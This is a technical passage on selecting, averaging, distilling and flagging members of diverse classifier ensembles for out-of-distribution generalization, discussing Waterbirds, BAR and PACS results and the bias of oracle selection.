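A selection method can find a good member only if training produced one. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that diversity alone does not guarantee this. For two-class data with $n$ test images, there can be $2n - 1$ members that all fit the training data but do no better than chance on the test images, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those images. With four test photographs of birds, for example, six members can each classify a different pair correctly, and a seventh can classify none correctly. Any two of these seven members agree on at most two photographs, so they are diverse by this measure, but none classifies more than two correctly.

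The theorem covers what is possible, and real networks are not arbitrary functions, but experiments by Benoit and colleagues are consistent with it. They tested two methods that make members disagree on unlabelled images, and always reported the best member's performance. Going from two members to five brought no meaningful improvement, while replacing the best pretrained network with the second-best lowered performance by up to 20 points. More members did help the gradient penalty on the collages, perhaps because the collages contain four features of very different difficulty.

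Lee and colleagues report a clear example of a set with nothing worth selecting. They removed every training image from Waterbirds in which the background did not match the bird, then trained two members with each method. The figures are accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, one member selected with target labels | 36.0% |
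| Gradient penalty | 33.4% |
| Disagreement on unlabelled target images, one member selected | 82.4% |

Target labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble because neither member relied on the bird. The gradient penalty was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was tested with only two members and no unlabelled target images, but the result shows that it can fail completely on photographs with a perfect shortcut.

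### Results on activities and artistic styles

Published results are easier to judge when they report the average member, the averaged ensemble and the best member separately. Teney and colleagues do this for two benchmarks. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) contains photographs of activities whose backgrounds change between training and testing, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. PACS contains seven classes of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth, and the table averages the four possible tests. Each set of models has 64 small classifiers on frozen features.

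| Benchmark | Training | Average member | Averaged ensemble | Best member (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | No penalty | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities | Penalty on gradient length | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Activities | Penalty on size of logits | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Activities | Gradient penalty between members | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Styles | No penalty | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
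| Styles | Gradient penalty between members | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

On activities, the gradient penalty raised the average member by 2.4 points and the best member by 2.2, so the gap between them did not widen. If the penalty had mainly spread members over good and bad features, the best member should have gained more than the average. Two simpler penalties, which act on each member separately, produced an equally good best member, within the variation between runs. The gradient penalty's advantage was clearer for the averaged ensemble, at 66.1% against 65.2%.

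Teney and colleagues expected the penalty to produce both better and worse members, and were surprised that the members' average performance rose. They think this happened because ordinary training already finds the simplest solution, so any change moves towards more complex ones, which happen to work better on these photographs. The penalty can also shorten the gradients as a side effect, which one of the simpler penalties does directly.

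The results on styles fit the intended effect a little better, since the best member gained 1.3 points and the average 0.9. The best member improved most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and stayed at 96.2% on photographs. Neither benchmark has a feature-randomization table, so the gains don't show that the members used people in one case and places in another.

### The objection to oracle selection

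Reporting the best of 64 members can make a large set look better than it is, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 64 members all have a true accuracy of 65%, make independent errors and are tested on 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the highest would typically be about 68.5%. That 3.5-point gain from chance is larger than any gain in the table.

Members tested on the same images make many of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller. The ordinary sets also had 64 members and the same oracle, which removes much of the advantage, but perhaps not all of it. If the penalty makes members' errors less alike, chance can raise the best member's score more.

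Teney and colleagues reply that oracle selection measures what an ideal selection method could achieve, and that a real application would use separate validation data to choose. They also argue that published single-model methods have gone through a similar selection, because researchers rarely publish a method that fails on the test set. That may make the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make either score a good estimate of performance on new data.

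Their cross-dataset check is a better test of whether the best member was just lucky. They took the member that scored highest on the art paintings in PACS and used it, without further training, to find horses and people in another image collection, VLCS. If luck alone had made it the best, its advantage should have disappeared. The best member trained with the gradient penalty reached an AUC of 79.66 (100 is perfect), compared with 74.57 for the best ordinary member and 76.29 for the strongest alternative, a penalty on the absolute size of the gradient's entries.

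This is good evidence that the selected member generalized better, but it is only one check with two classes, and Teney and colleagues had used the art paintings while developing the method. The same experiment also shows that the two scores can be only loosely related. When the gradient penalty was combined with the penalty on logits, the best member scored 86.1% on art paintings, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary member, but its AUC on VLCS was 74.51, no better than the ordinary member's.

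### Averaging, choosing, distilling and flagging

Averaging needs no further labels, and it worked on the activities. But it restores the shortcut whenever the members that rely on the shortcut outnumber the others or are more confident. Suppose a photo shows a bird on a lawn, and a shape model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 while a sky model gives it 0.001. Their log-odds are 2.2 and −6.9, which average to about −2.4, or a probability of 9%. Averaging the probabilities gives 45%, so both methods misclassify the bird.

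A set trained with the gradient penalty may contain many such members, since more members relied on the easy digits in the collages than on the objects. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues report that simple averaging "completely failed" on the collages. On the artistic styles, the average of all 64 members scored slightly below a typical member. A developer should therefore add the average as another row in the feature-randomization table before using it.

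Choosing one member avoids the shortcut if the choice is right, and running that member takes no more compute than running an ordinary model. But the chosen member may ignore other useful features. If shape and plumage are both reliable, a model that uses both can recognize a bird when one is hidden.

Distillation can combine selected members in one new model. On the collages, Teney and colleagues trained a new network on the pixels of two selected members at a time, as they did with feature channels on the tissue images. Three rounds raised the average of the best accuracies only from 84.8% to 85.4%, because fine-tuning had already brought the members close to the upper bound of 85.5%.

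Members still need to be selected carefully before distillation, because if a sky model is among them, its pixels go into the new training images. *Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (2024) describes another approach, in which classifiers trained on different examples and feature subspaces supply labels for one network with several heads. The network learns from the classifiers' varied views, but it can also learn a shortcut that many of them share.

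A developer who cannot yet select a member can keep them all and send the cases on which they disagree to a person. A shape model and a sky model would disagree about a bird on a lawn, so the image would go to review. Two sky models would not trigger a review, because both would confidently give the same wrong answer. *REALITrees* (2026) likewise argues that when a committee of models chooses which examples a person should label, near-identical members give redundant votes and miss cases on which other equally plausible models would disagree.

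Too much disagreement is also a problem, because reviewers cannot check every case. The developer should measure the share of ordinary cases on which the members disagree and the share of known errors that this disagreement reveals. After enough reviews, the developer can also use the reviewers' labels to choose one member, because the labels cover the cases that best distinguish the members.
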